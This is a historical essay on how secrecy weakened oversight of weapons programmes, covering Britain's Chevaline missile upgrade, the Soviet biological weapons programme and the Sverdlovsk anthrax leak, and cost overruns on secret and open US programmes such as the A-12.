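The Soviet Union then built a large missile force. By 1970 it had 1,440 intercontinental missiles, although the CIA had forecast no more than 700. Satellites could count existing silos but could not show how many more the Soviet government planned to dig. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the build-up to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the Soviet government was determined never to be so far behind again. That would make the build-up partly a response to American strength. But the Soviet Union kept building after it drew level in 1969, so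 the wish to catch up does not fully explain it.

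## Chevaline: a British nuclear upgrade hidden from Parliament

Britain also had to plan against Soviet forces it could not fully see, and it had a much smaller budget than the United States. From the late 1960s it relied on four submarines, each carrying 16 American Polaris missiles with British warheads. The Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, and British officials feared that the warheads would not get through.

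Each missile released three warheads, which travelled close together towards the same target, so one interceptor with a large nuclear warhead might destroy all three. Britain could count on having only one submarine at sea. That submarine's 48 warheads would arrive in 16 clusters, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union up to 100 interceptors around Moscow.

Chevaline was a new front end for the missile. Engineers removed one of the three warheads and used the space and weight for 27 decoys that looked like warheads to Soviet radar. They also hardened the two remaining warheads against the radiation from an interceptor's explosion. One submarine could then release 464 objects, only 32 of them warheads. The changes cut the missile's range from about 2,500 nautical miles to 1,950, which left the submarines a smaller area of sea to hide in.

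### Four governments

Chevaline began in the late 1960s. *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (Stoddart and Baylis, 2003) reports that four successive governments kept it secret, even from many Cabinet members. Edward Heath's Conservative government chose the design in 1973 and planned to announce it, but lost office early the next year. Harold Wilson's Labour government then made the main funding decision and dropped the plan to announce it. Wilson had promised not to develop a new generation of nuclear weapons, so he had a political as well as a military reason to keep the project secret.

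Parliament voted money for Chevaline every year without knowing it. A defence minister, Lord Strathcona, eventually told the House of Lords that the money had been in Vote 2 of Class I of the Supply Estimates, the government's published requests for funds (Hansard, 1980). Anyone could read the heading, but they couldn't tell from it what the money was for, as with the Manhattan Project's "expediting production" line.

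Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's Defence Secretary, announced the programme in the Commons on 24 January 1980. He gave its name, its purpose and a cost of about £1,000 million, and said this was the first Commons debate on nuclear defence in 15 years (Hansard, 1980). Chevaline's development was nearly complete by then, so MPs had little left to decide.

Ministers still refused to give details. A week later the Labour MP Michael Meacher asked for the spending in each year since 1970 and the plans for the next ten. Pym replied that any breakdown would reveal the project's timetable (Hansard, 1980). In March he declined to say when Chevaline would be operational (Hansard, 1980). In May Strathcona refused to give yearly figures, saying they could reveal the scope of the work.

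### From £175 million to £1,000 million

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, criticised the project in its ninth report of 1981–82. Its chairman, Robert Sheldon, summarised the report in a 1984 debate (Hansard, 1984). The project had started in 1972 with an expected cost of £175 million. The latest estimate was £1,000 million, or £530 million in 1972 prices, and the project was running five years late.

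Other ministers gave figures on different price bases. Viscount Trenchard, a defence minister, told the Lords that the estimate had been £240 million when funding was decided in 1974 (Hansard, 1982). Another minister put the capital cost at about £2,000 million in 1985 prices (Hansard, 1985).

| Estimate | Amount | Prices used |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 1972 | £175 million | 1972 |
| At the funding decision, 1974 | £240 million | 1974 |
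| Announced in 1980 | About £1,000 million | Mixed |
| The same total, adjusted | £530 million | 1972 |
| Given in 1985 | About £2,000 million | 1984–85 |

The £1,000 million mixes prices from different years. According to a later answer in Hansard, it is the money already spent plus the remaining costs at September 1980 prices, so it understates what the whole project would have cost in 1980 money.

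In real terms, Chevaline cost three times as much as planned. Inflation accounts for £470 million of the £825 million increase since 1972, and real growth for the other £355 million, in 1972 prices. But much of that inflation applied to work that was not in the original budget. If the project had stayed within budget, inflation would have raised the bill from £175 million to only about £330 million.

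The 1985 answer also gave the cost of the original Polaris programme, some £330 million between 1963 and 1972. The minister roughly estimated that changes in prices and exchange rates had since increased that sum tenfold. On his figures, the new front end cost about three-fifths as much as the original programme.

The Public Accounts Committee objected that the government had spent so much on Chevaline without accounting to Parliament, but did not say whether Britain should have built it. Sheldon called the lack of accountability "unsatisfactory and unacceptable" and said that many people were offended that even Cabinet members had not known. After the report, the Ministry of Defence began giving the committee information on defence projects costing more than £100 million. In 1982 it also agreed to report secret projects costing more than £250 million, according to the Public Accounts Committee's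 *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024).

### What outsiders might have changed

Chevaline was necessary only if Britain had to be able to hit Moscow. The campaign group Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012) traces this requirement to 1962, when the Joint Intelligence Committee set two standards for unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union. One was the destruction of five cities and the other the destruction of twenty, and both lists included Moscow. A 1972 study recommended that British weapons be able to penetrate Soviet defences.

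Britain could have planned to use its existing missiles against cities outside the defended area. There was a serious case for targeting Moscow as well, since it was the centre of Soviet government and the Soviet Union had chosen to defend it. But few people outside the programme could weigh that case against the cost. Pym publicly argued for a British deterrent on the grounds that Soviet leaders would have to worry about a second country deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. An MP who had known about Chevaline in 1974 could have asked whether creating that worry required being able to destroy Moscow in particular.

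Outsiders might also have questioned the design. The Royal Navy wanted Poseidon, a newer American missile that carried at least ten warheads, partly so that the two navies could share spare parts and repair facilities. Ministers chose Chevaline instead, and Britain had to pay to reopen production lines for Polaris parts. By March 1982 the government had come to agree with the Navy. Defence Secretary John Nott, explaining the choice of the American Trident II missile, told the Commons that Chevaline had shown the "financial and operational penalties" of a system unique to Britain (Hansard, 1982).

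The ministers who made the decision knew of this objection, because the Navy had lobbied them against Chevaline, but secrecy prevented the Navy from making its case to Parliament. Even in an open debate, Poseidon might not have won. Senior members of the development team later said that Chevaline was not the best option or, with hindsight, the cheapest, but that the practical alternative was no upgrade at all. If they were right, openness might have led Britain to cancel the upgrade rather than choose a better one.

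The best opportunity for scrutiny was probably between 1975 and 1979, when full development was under way and costs were rising. Sheldon said his committee expected projects to have measurable objectives and enough monitoring to correct failures in time. Yearly reports could have shown MPs that Chevaline was far over budget early enough for cancellation to save a substantial amount, whereas by 1979 it would have saved little. Competition also did little to hold down the price. Trenchard believed most of the contract work was non-competitive, though he said officials regulated the profits closely.

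The estimate changed little after the project became public. It was still about £1,000 million in March 1983 (Hansard, 1983) and later reached £1,030 million. This is weak evidence that openness controls costs, because Pym had told Meacher that spending had already peaked.

### The ministers' defence

Trenchard blamed inflation and the difficulty of estimating costs "at the frontiers of technology", and thought £1,000 million was very good value. Inflation cannot explain why the real cost tripled, but the technical difficulty was genuine. The United States had worked on a similar decoy system, Antelope, but abandoned it because adding warheads was becoming cheaper. Britain kept developing the idea for a fleet of only four submarines, so it could not spread the cost over a large force. Its limited budget also made an upgrade more attractive than buying extra submarines, which looked like the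 most expensive option. Open programmes using new technology often overrun too, so secrecy may not have caused the overrun.

The government also had a good military reason for secrecy. Pym said that deterrence is "primarily about what the other side thinks". Announcing Chevaline in 1974 would have revealed to Soviet leaders that Britain doubted whether its existing missiles could reach Moscow, several years before Britain could fix the problem. Publishing details of the decoys would have helped Soviet engineers distinguish them from warheads.

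This is a better reason for hiding the design than for hiding the cost from all of Parliament. A few cleared MPs could have examined the budget in private without learning how the decoys worked. Heath's government had also been willing to announce the project when the weakness was new, and Pym announced it more than two years before it entered service. Both Conservative governments evidently thought they could reveal the project's existence without fatally damaging deterrence.

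### Overrun or overbuilding?

Chevaline plainly ran over budget, but it is much harder to call it overbuilding, because Britain kept the same four submarines and reduced the number of warheads on each from 48 to 32. Even Scottish CND, which opposes British nuclear weapons, says that the Ministry of Defence never sought the very large numbers of weapons that some of its studies implied.

Britain could have threatened other cities without Chevaline, but this shows that it bought more capability than deterrence required only if one rejects the Moscow requirement. The project is therefore better evidence that secrecy removes checks than that secrecy enlarges arsenals.

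### Scrutiny of nuclear spending today

Britain no longer hides the existence of its main nuclear programmes, but MPs still complain that they cannot examine them properly. The Defence Nuclear Enterprise, the network of organisations that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and submarines, cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 per cent of the defence budget. The Public Accounts Committee's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026) says that the Ministry of Defence was not giving Parliament "sufficient transparency" about this spending.

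West, reporting on the committee's findings in the UK Defence Journal, says nine nuclear programmes will each cost more than £10 billion over their lifetimes. The ministry publishes a budget of £41 billion for the new Dreadnought submarines, including £10 billion for contingencies, and says it is keeping to that budget. The committee found that information about other programmes was "too vague" for Parliament to understand what they covered, what they cost or how the costs had changed.

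The ministry still withholds some of the same kinds of information as Pym did. *The Compelling Case for Parliament to Scrutinise the UK's Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, a paper by Nuclear Education Trust and British Pugwash, which both want more disclosure, notes that the ministry has refused on security grounds to give the planned in-service dates of important nuclear upgrades. The ministry also published no annual update to Parliament on the deterrent in 2023 or 2024. By contrast, the Commons Defence Committee examined the Trident programme every year from 1986 to 1994, while Britain was building the submarines that carry the missiles. In June 2025 the committee's chair told the Commons that nuclear spending "remains largely outside meaningful parliamentary scrutiny" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

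Some of the trouble is poor bookkeeping. The National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* reports that the state auditor refused to give the ministry's 2024–25 accounts a clean opinion, partly because records were missing for some unfinished projects. According to the UK Defence Journal, records were missing for more than £6 billion of assets because the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the warheads, had misclassified spending as far back as 2007. Auditors with access found the problem, but only after many years.

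In its 2024 report, the Public Accounts Committee described weak arrangements for scrutinising secret spending. The government might brief only one or two MPs, orally and in confidence. Those MPs could not take advice from colleagues, write a report or easily follow a project over time. The committee said that secret projects often have the same kinds of problems as open ones, but did not claim that they go wrong more often. It was concerned that Parliament could neither see the problems nor do anything about them. It recommended a new select committee, appointed by the House of Commons and supported by the National Audit Office, that could take evidence in private.

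At the time, a Ministry of Defence spokesman told The Herald that the deterrent required "the highest levels of discretion" and was accountable to Parliament. Two years later, the government agreed to seek a new committee, which will need the approval of the House, according to *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (UK Government, 2026). The terms differ from those the Public Accounts Committee had proposed. In a letter of 5 June 2026, the government said that the Prime Minister would appoint the members and that they would meet only in private (UK Government, 2026). They would publish only an annual summary of their work, agreed with the government, and would report their substantive findings only to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. Later that month, the Defence Secretary and the Leader of the Commons added that the committee could appoint specialist advisers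 but could not share information with other committees (Jarvis and Campbell, 2026).

This would still be much better than briefing one or two MPs, because a permanent committee could use an auditor's report to question officials. Such a committee would have learned about Chevaline's rising cost in the 1970s. But it could have reported this only to the Prime Minister and Defence Secretary, who already knew, and not to the MPs who were approving the money.

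The Public Accounts Committee had urged the government not to let political uncertainty delay the new body. In September 2026 the ministry was still working with Parliament to set it up, according to *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money* (Allison, 2026). By then the nuclear enterprise had spent another £12 billion in 2025–26 and had received more authority to approve its own spending. The ministry says this authority allows faster decisions.

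## The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which developed diseases for use against people, livestock and crops, faced even fewer outside checks than Chevaline or the American nuclear arsenal. Chevaline's managers avoided parliamentary scrutiny for years, but Britain had MPs, auditors and newspapers that could eventually criticise them, while the Soviet Union had no independent legislators, auditors or press.

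The evidence about the Soviet programme is also thinner. Russia still keeps the documents on the main decisions secret, and most of what historians know comes from scientists who defected or later gave interviews. None of them had a high enough clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

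### Expanding the programme while negotiating a ban

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States.

The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The resulting convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

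At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, which dated from 1928. The expanded programme would use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were then inventing.

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the programme's expansion, including the Soviet Union's good chance of keeping it secret. The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections improved that chance. But the treaty also led to stricter secrecy, with the programme classified even more highly than nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal and the government could never admit to it.

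Inspections might not have prevented the expansion. The Soviet Union could have refused to sign a treaty that required them, although that would have warned other governments. Inspectors would also have struggled to tell offensive work from the defensive research that the Biological Weapons Convention allows.

The treaty still has no inspections. In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told its members that it provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A working group is supposed to recommend improvements, including on verification, to a conference in 2027. It had five days of negotiation left after its August session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

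### "Offer one weapon"

Soviet biology was far behind Western biology around 1970. Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state had suppressed the field for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious chemist, wanted to catch up. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970 and soon afterwards became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body.

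Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that he could get money quickly only by promoting the military uses of genetic engineering. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the subject, modelled on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

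Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described the memorandum, had only heard about it from friends, and Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed for their history of the programme agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win support for it. Several said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and wanted power and money to distribute.

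He got funding for both kinds of work. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would do much of the weapons research. Another edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

Scientists exaggerate the military value of their work in open programmes too. But few independent biologists or doctors could have challenged Ovchinnikov's claims, because they did not know he was making them.

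### Who decided

Ovchinnikov also needed the support of the General Staff, which planned Soviet forces. His main ally there was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the biological programme since the 1950s. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving little, and some officials in the Defence Ministry thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov an argument for keeping the programme. The General Staff replaced his directorate with a new one, the 15th, which he led until 1985.

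The Politburo could refuse the military but seldom questioned it. Vitaly Tsygichko, a Soviet analyst, recalled that under Brezhnev there was "essentially no political oversight" of decisions about forces. Military intelligence sometimes gave the General Staff hugely exaggerated figures for American forces, and the General Staff used them to get money from the Politburo.

Slides published by the University of Maryland (2013) describe another body, the Military Industrial Commission, as responsible for overseeing every stage of every Soviet weapon. Zilinskas believes that the commission played little part in the original decision, because few of its officials knew about either the programme or the new biology. It became important later, and Leitenberg names its senior officials, the 15th Directorate and a small group of leading scientists as the people who kept the programme going. Like the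 American Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the commission had access and authority but used them to support the programme it oversaw.

The programme probably escaped control for reasons besides secrecy. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left nuclear forces to the generals as well, so the Soviet Union might have overbuilt biological weapons even if more officials had known about them. But the extra secrecy reduced the number of sceptics inside the military, since only a few people on the General Staff knew that an expansion was being discussed.

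### Did American disinformation encourage the programme?

Supporters of the expansion argued that the United States was working on similar weapons. This was false after 1969, but the US government had helped to make it believable. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

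Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, reports that they thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists had convinced him that the messages did not affect the decision, and that the Central Committee documents he had seen never mention the messages.

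Those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they reveal little about what officials believed in 1971. Some influence is plausible, since the false messages arrived while Moscow was considering the expansion. But Smirnov and Ovchinnikov could also have used a 1970 article in an American army journal about possible weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would usually have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may have read the American one in the same way. The disinformation could have helped persuade a few doubters, but there is no good evidence that the expansion depended on it.

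American openness did little to correct the Soviet belief that the United States still had a biological weapons programme. Journalists watched the United States destroy its biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over but may not have told anyone else. Meanwhile, the KGB was telling scientists in the secret laboratories that the American programme had continued.

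### Large capacity, short reach

The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. They belonged to Biopreparat and the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. Seven or eight of the plants were kept in reserve for a major war. Leitenberg says that together these plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

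Most of the staff did not know what their work was for. Zilinskas (2006) explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that each secret activity had a "legend", or cover story. The Soviet Union also had a real, secret programme to defend itself against biological attack. If a local official asked what a Biopreparat institute was doing, the staff could say that it was secret defensive work, which gave the official a reason to stop asking before he learned of the weapons programme.

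Despite this capacity, all the known delivery systems were for aircraft that could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, although others had reported one.

It is difficult to say how much of this was overbuilding, because nobody outside the Russian government knows the programme's purpose. Former weapons scientists suggested that the Soviet Union might have used the weapons against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, but the aircraft could not have done this. Many of the scientists thought the target was China. The weapons could not deter anyone, since the Soviet Union denied having them.

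The United States destroyed its stockpile in 1971 and 1972, so from then on the Soviet Union was building weapons to counter an American programme that no longer existed. China might have been a separate reason to build them, but not a reason to match American research.

Soviet leaders eventually decided that their stockpile of biological weapons was too large. In November 1986 officials began discussing a plan to destroy it while keeping the rest of the programme, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a gradual reduction. He was also trying to cut other weapons, so his decision reflected more than a judgement about biological ones. The stockpile in 1990 still contained only older strains without genetic modifications, although genetic engineering had been the main argument for the expansion.

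The programme's managers continued to promote it. In July 1989 Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told a Politburo commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. According to an official's notes, reproduced in slides from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), he put the cost at $1 for biological weapons, $800 for nuclear weapons and $2,000 for conventional ones. Even if his figures were right, low cost is a weak argument for a weapon with no clear use.

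### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that people who had worked in the programme later said maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

Secrecy may not have caused the leak, since a worker can forget a filter in an open factory too, but it probably affected how many people were in danger. In the 1930s a scientist from an earlier weapons institute unknowingly carried plague to Moscow, where he and two other people died. The Kremlin then moved the institute to a remote island. But after the war the military put the new plant in a former infantry school in Sverdlovsk, where the neighbours did not know about the danger and so could not object.

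The government relied almost entirely on soldiers to respond to the outbreak and hid the exact nature of the disease. It blamed tainted meat and refused to let foreign investigators visit. Boris Yeltsin, then the regional party chief, later said that the head of the KGB had told the defence minister to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin believed this had happened, but the military had moved the work elsewhere. Zilinskas identifies the new site as Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

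The cover story misled capable people abroad. American intelligence analysts suspected an accident at the plant, partly because satellite photographs showed roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He had reason to doubt it, since much of it was second-hand and an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". That September the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) described the evidence for the American accusations as "largely discredited".

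Meselson changed his mind after he was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. His team found signs in the autopsy samples that the victims had inhaled anthrax, and traced nearly all of them to a narrow zone downwind of the military site. He published this conclusion in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

### Why pressure on Gorbachev and Yeltsin failed

Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. In January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published the documents that followed. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having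 biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew its wording the next day.

In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested formally. Gorbachev asked Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, for an explanation, and Zaikov sent him a very selective account. Leitenberg writes that military officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

Although Gorbachev was a victim of these lies, Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove he knew about the illegal programme, yet he repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. When Margaret Thatcher raised the subject in June 1990, he told her that the country apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". American and British officials pressed him or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times before the attempted coup of August 1991.

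Gorbachev was in a weak position to confront the military. Soviet cities were short of food, several republics wanted independence, and he had begun to rely on hardliners. The West had other priorities too. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, for political reasons neither he nor President George H. W. Bush mentioned the programme at their December 1989 summit.

As Russia's president, Yeltsin went further, and in 1992 he admitted that the programme had existed and banned it. That September Russia signed a joint statement promising the United States and Britain access to its military biological sites. But Yeltsin left in place the officers who had run the programme and advised him to continue it. Russian negotiators stalled on access from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996. Yeltsin had lost interest long before then, despite appeals from President Bill Clinton.

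Western governments paid to convert Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture facilities to civilian work, and in the process gained enough access to confirm the change. But the military's three main biological institutes stayed closed to them. Russia now says that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

Both leaders depended on the programme's own managers to carry out their orders and to report whether they had done so. Foreign pressure could produce promises and even an admission, but it gave neither man an independent way to check the managers' reports.

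### Why the United States stopped

Nixon's administration justified ending the US biological weapons programme partly by questioning the weapons' usefulness. It called them unpredictable, and the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Some Soviet officials had similar doubts in the same years, but their government expanded its programme. Such doubts made it easier for a leader to give up the weapons but did not guarantee it.

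It is less clear that openness led to Nixon's decision. The American programme was more visible than the Soviet one, and two retired Soviet generals later cited US budget documents about biological research. But the American military was not candid either. When 6,400 sheep died near a test centre in Utah in 1968, military officials denied any involvement. A Soviet journalist recalled the episode in *Military Secret* (Zenova, 1990), an article demanding an investigation of Sverdlovsk. Leitenberg calls Nixon's announcement "highly unusual and unanticipated", which suggests that he was not giving in to public pressure.

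Nixon's choice is the most direct explanation. He considered whether the United States needed these weapons at all, while Brezhnev mostly left such questions to the military. But Yeltsin also ordered an end to his country's programme, and his order was not enough to end it. Nixon's order succeeded partly because the government converted the laboratories and let journalists watch it destroy the weapons. Yet for more than a year, the FBI and the Army kept telling the Soviet Union that the American programme was continuing, without the National Security Council's knowledge. Openness is therefore a better explanation for why Nixon's decision lasted than for why he made it.

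## Secret and open programmes compared

Historians have studied the American nuclear arsenal, Chevaline and the Soviet biological weapons programme largely because something went wrong with them, so these cases are a poor sample for judging whether secrecy was to blame.

Suppose a country runs 100 secret weapons programmes and 100 open ones, and 30 of each go badly wrong. Secrecy makes no difference to the failure rate, but a historian who reads only about the 30 secret failures will find secrecy every time and may conclude that it caused them. To avoid this selection bias, the historian also has to look at secret programmes that succeeded and at open programmes.

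The bias can also make secret programmes look better than they were. A government can cancel a failed secret project without admitting that it existed, and it has good reason to publicise a success. Outsiders sometimes learn of a secret failure only by luck. Navy sources told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the classified price of a missile called Tacit Rainbow had risen from $30,000 to $300,000. Investigators had served a search warrant on the missile's manufacturer earlier the same month.

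### Six programmes side by side

The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth (hard for radar to detect) attack aircraft for US Navy carriers. Switzerland bought the French Mirage III fighter in the 1960s. Sentinel is the missile the US Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III. The Super Hornet is a carrier aircraft the US Navy developed in the 1990s. The costs below are in the prices of different years, so they are comparable only within a row.

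| Programme | Planned | Outcome | Who could see the figures | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret, troubled:** A-12 | 858 aircraft; development for at most $4.8 billion | No aircraft; development estimate of $7.5 billion at cancellation | Navy managers, the contractors, a few cleared officials and legislators | A Pentagon cost analyst, once he had access |
| **Secret, successful:** U-2 | 20 aircraft for about $22 million, without engines | 20 aircraft for about $19 million | The CIA, a few other officials, a handful of legislators | No serious cost problem |
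| **Secret, successful:** F-117 | A first batch of about 20 aircraft | 59 production aircraft; about $6.6 billion including development | Air Force managers, a few cleared officials and legislators | Engineers and test pilots (delays and a crash) |
| **Open, troubled:** Mirage | 100 aircraft for 871 million francs | 57 aircraft, after a request for 1,447 million francs | Parliament and the public, but not all the costs | The government, when it needed more money; then a parliamentary inquiry |
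| **Open, troubled:** Sentinel | More than 600 missiles for $77.7 billion | Same number; estimate of $140.9 billion in 2024 | Congress and the public | The Air Force, which had to report it by law |
| **Open, well run:** Super Hornet | Development for $4.9 billion; 1,000 aircraft | Development within the limit; purchase cut to 548 in 1997 and changed several times since | Congress, its auditors and the public | Test pilots (a flaw in the wing) |

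### The A-12: an overrun that took a day or two to find

The Navy began the A-12 in 1984 to replace its A-6 attack aircraft and ran the project as a special access programme from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a development contract with a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The companies had to pay any costs above the ceiling.

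The ceiling should have encouraged the companies to control costs, but it also gave them a reason to hide an overrun. The government was paying up to 80 per cent of their costs as the work went on, and had to reduce those payments if its official cost forecast passed the ceiling. When it finally did so in September 1990, it cut them by about a tenth. Chester Paul Beach, the lawyer who led the Navy's inquiry, thought the companies' need for cash gave them "an incentive to be optimistic", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). Auditors later found that the government had overpaid by $227 million.

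Several people saw the overrun coming. The table follows their warnings through the Pentagon.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Forecast | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Up to $200 million over the ceiling | The programme manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over and a year late | They withdrew it after the Navy Secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief disagreed |
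| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion over and a year late | The acquisition chief did not press it on the Defense Secretary |
| May 1990 | The contractors, talking to the programme manager | Very likely over the ceiling | An admiral kept it from the Navy's acquisition chief |
| 1 June 1990 | The contractors, officially | An overrun they could not absorb | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney learned how bad it was |

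Christle's warning is the best evidence that secrecy mattered. His office routinely checked the costs of large defence contracts and was the one best able to interpret contractors' cost reports. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) explains that the office could not check the A-12 because the programme was so highly classified. Christle finally got access on 26 March 1990, during a review of four major aircraft programmes. He compared the contractors' monthly cost reports with those of earlier aircraft at a similar stage and found the overrun within a day or two. Abba worked for Christle and greatly admired him, but the Department of Defense Inspector General gives the same account of the analysis.

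Secrecy also obstructed oversight in smaller ways. Navy programme offices normally sent a performance report to headquarters, but the A-12 office did not, because the software for preparing it was on a computer in a building without security clearance, according to Aviation Week (1990). In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth and had to hand their notes to the contractor for a security review. The contractor lost one set, then concluded that the notes contained nothing classified. The Inspector General questioned why a company should ever get control of notes officials made while checking its work.

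But secrecy had kept out only one of these people, Christle. The Navy analyst and the contractors already had the figures, and their warnings still did not reach Cheney. In May 1990 the programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, wanted to tell the Navy's acquisition chief what the contractors had admitted. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, reportedly said he would not take a problem upstairs without a solution, because he might be given one he did not like. He told Elberfeld to cut his points to two pages. Someone then cut the paper to one page, and Calvert told Elberfeld not to bring it at all to the meeting, which was about buying the first six production aircraft. On 31 May the Navy ordered them for $1.198 billion, and the next day the contractors officially announced the overrun.

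Beach's inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had used them properly. It blamed the programme manager's judgement, weak supervision above him, and auditors at the two factories who had not done essential checks. The Navy forced one admiral into retirement and reassigned another. The inquiry also recommended fixing the gaps in oversight that security rules had created.

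Secrecy also weakened Christle's warning once he had given it. John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, thought Christle very knowledgeable but called him a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. He preferred the assurances of the Navy and the contractors. Christle was new to the A-12 only because the Pentagon had kept him out of the programme. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that it was in good shape.

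Congress had ordered the Pentagon to submit regular cost reports on the aircraft and two other secret programmes, and had declared that releasing their unclassified data would not harm national security (Congressional Research Service, 1989). These reports could help only if the managers who supplied the figures were candid.

Cheney refused to bail out the contractors, and the Navy cancelled the A-12 on 7 January 1991. By then the government had spent about $3 billion on it (GAO, 1991). The Navy's estimate for completing development had reached $7.5 billion, 57 per cent above the ceiling, while the contractors' estimate was $5.4 billion (GAO, *A-12 Contract and Material*). The government and the contractors fought over the cancellation in court until 2014.

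The A-12 would probably have overrun even as an open programme. The aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight, the contractors had too little experience with its composite materials, and they had allowed nine months for a stage of the work that normally took fourteen. They were also competing against each other to build an Air Force fighter, which a Pentagon analyst thought made them reluctant to share technology. Classification caused none of these problems, but it did delay an independent estimate, perhaps by a year, while the Navy kept spending.

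### Why the U-2 and F-117 succeeded

The U-2 was at least as secret as the A-12. In March 1955 the CIA agreed to pay Lockheed about $22 million for 20 of the spy planes, without engines, which the Air Force supplied. The first one flew that August. The final bill, including Lockheed's profit, was about $19 million. The money came from a reserve fund that the CIA's director controlled, so Congress as a whole never voted on it.

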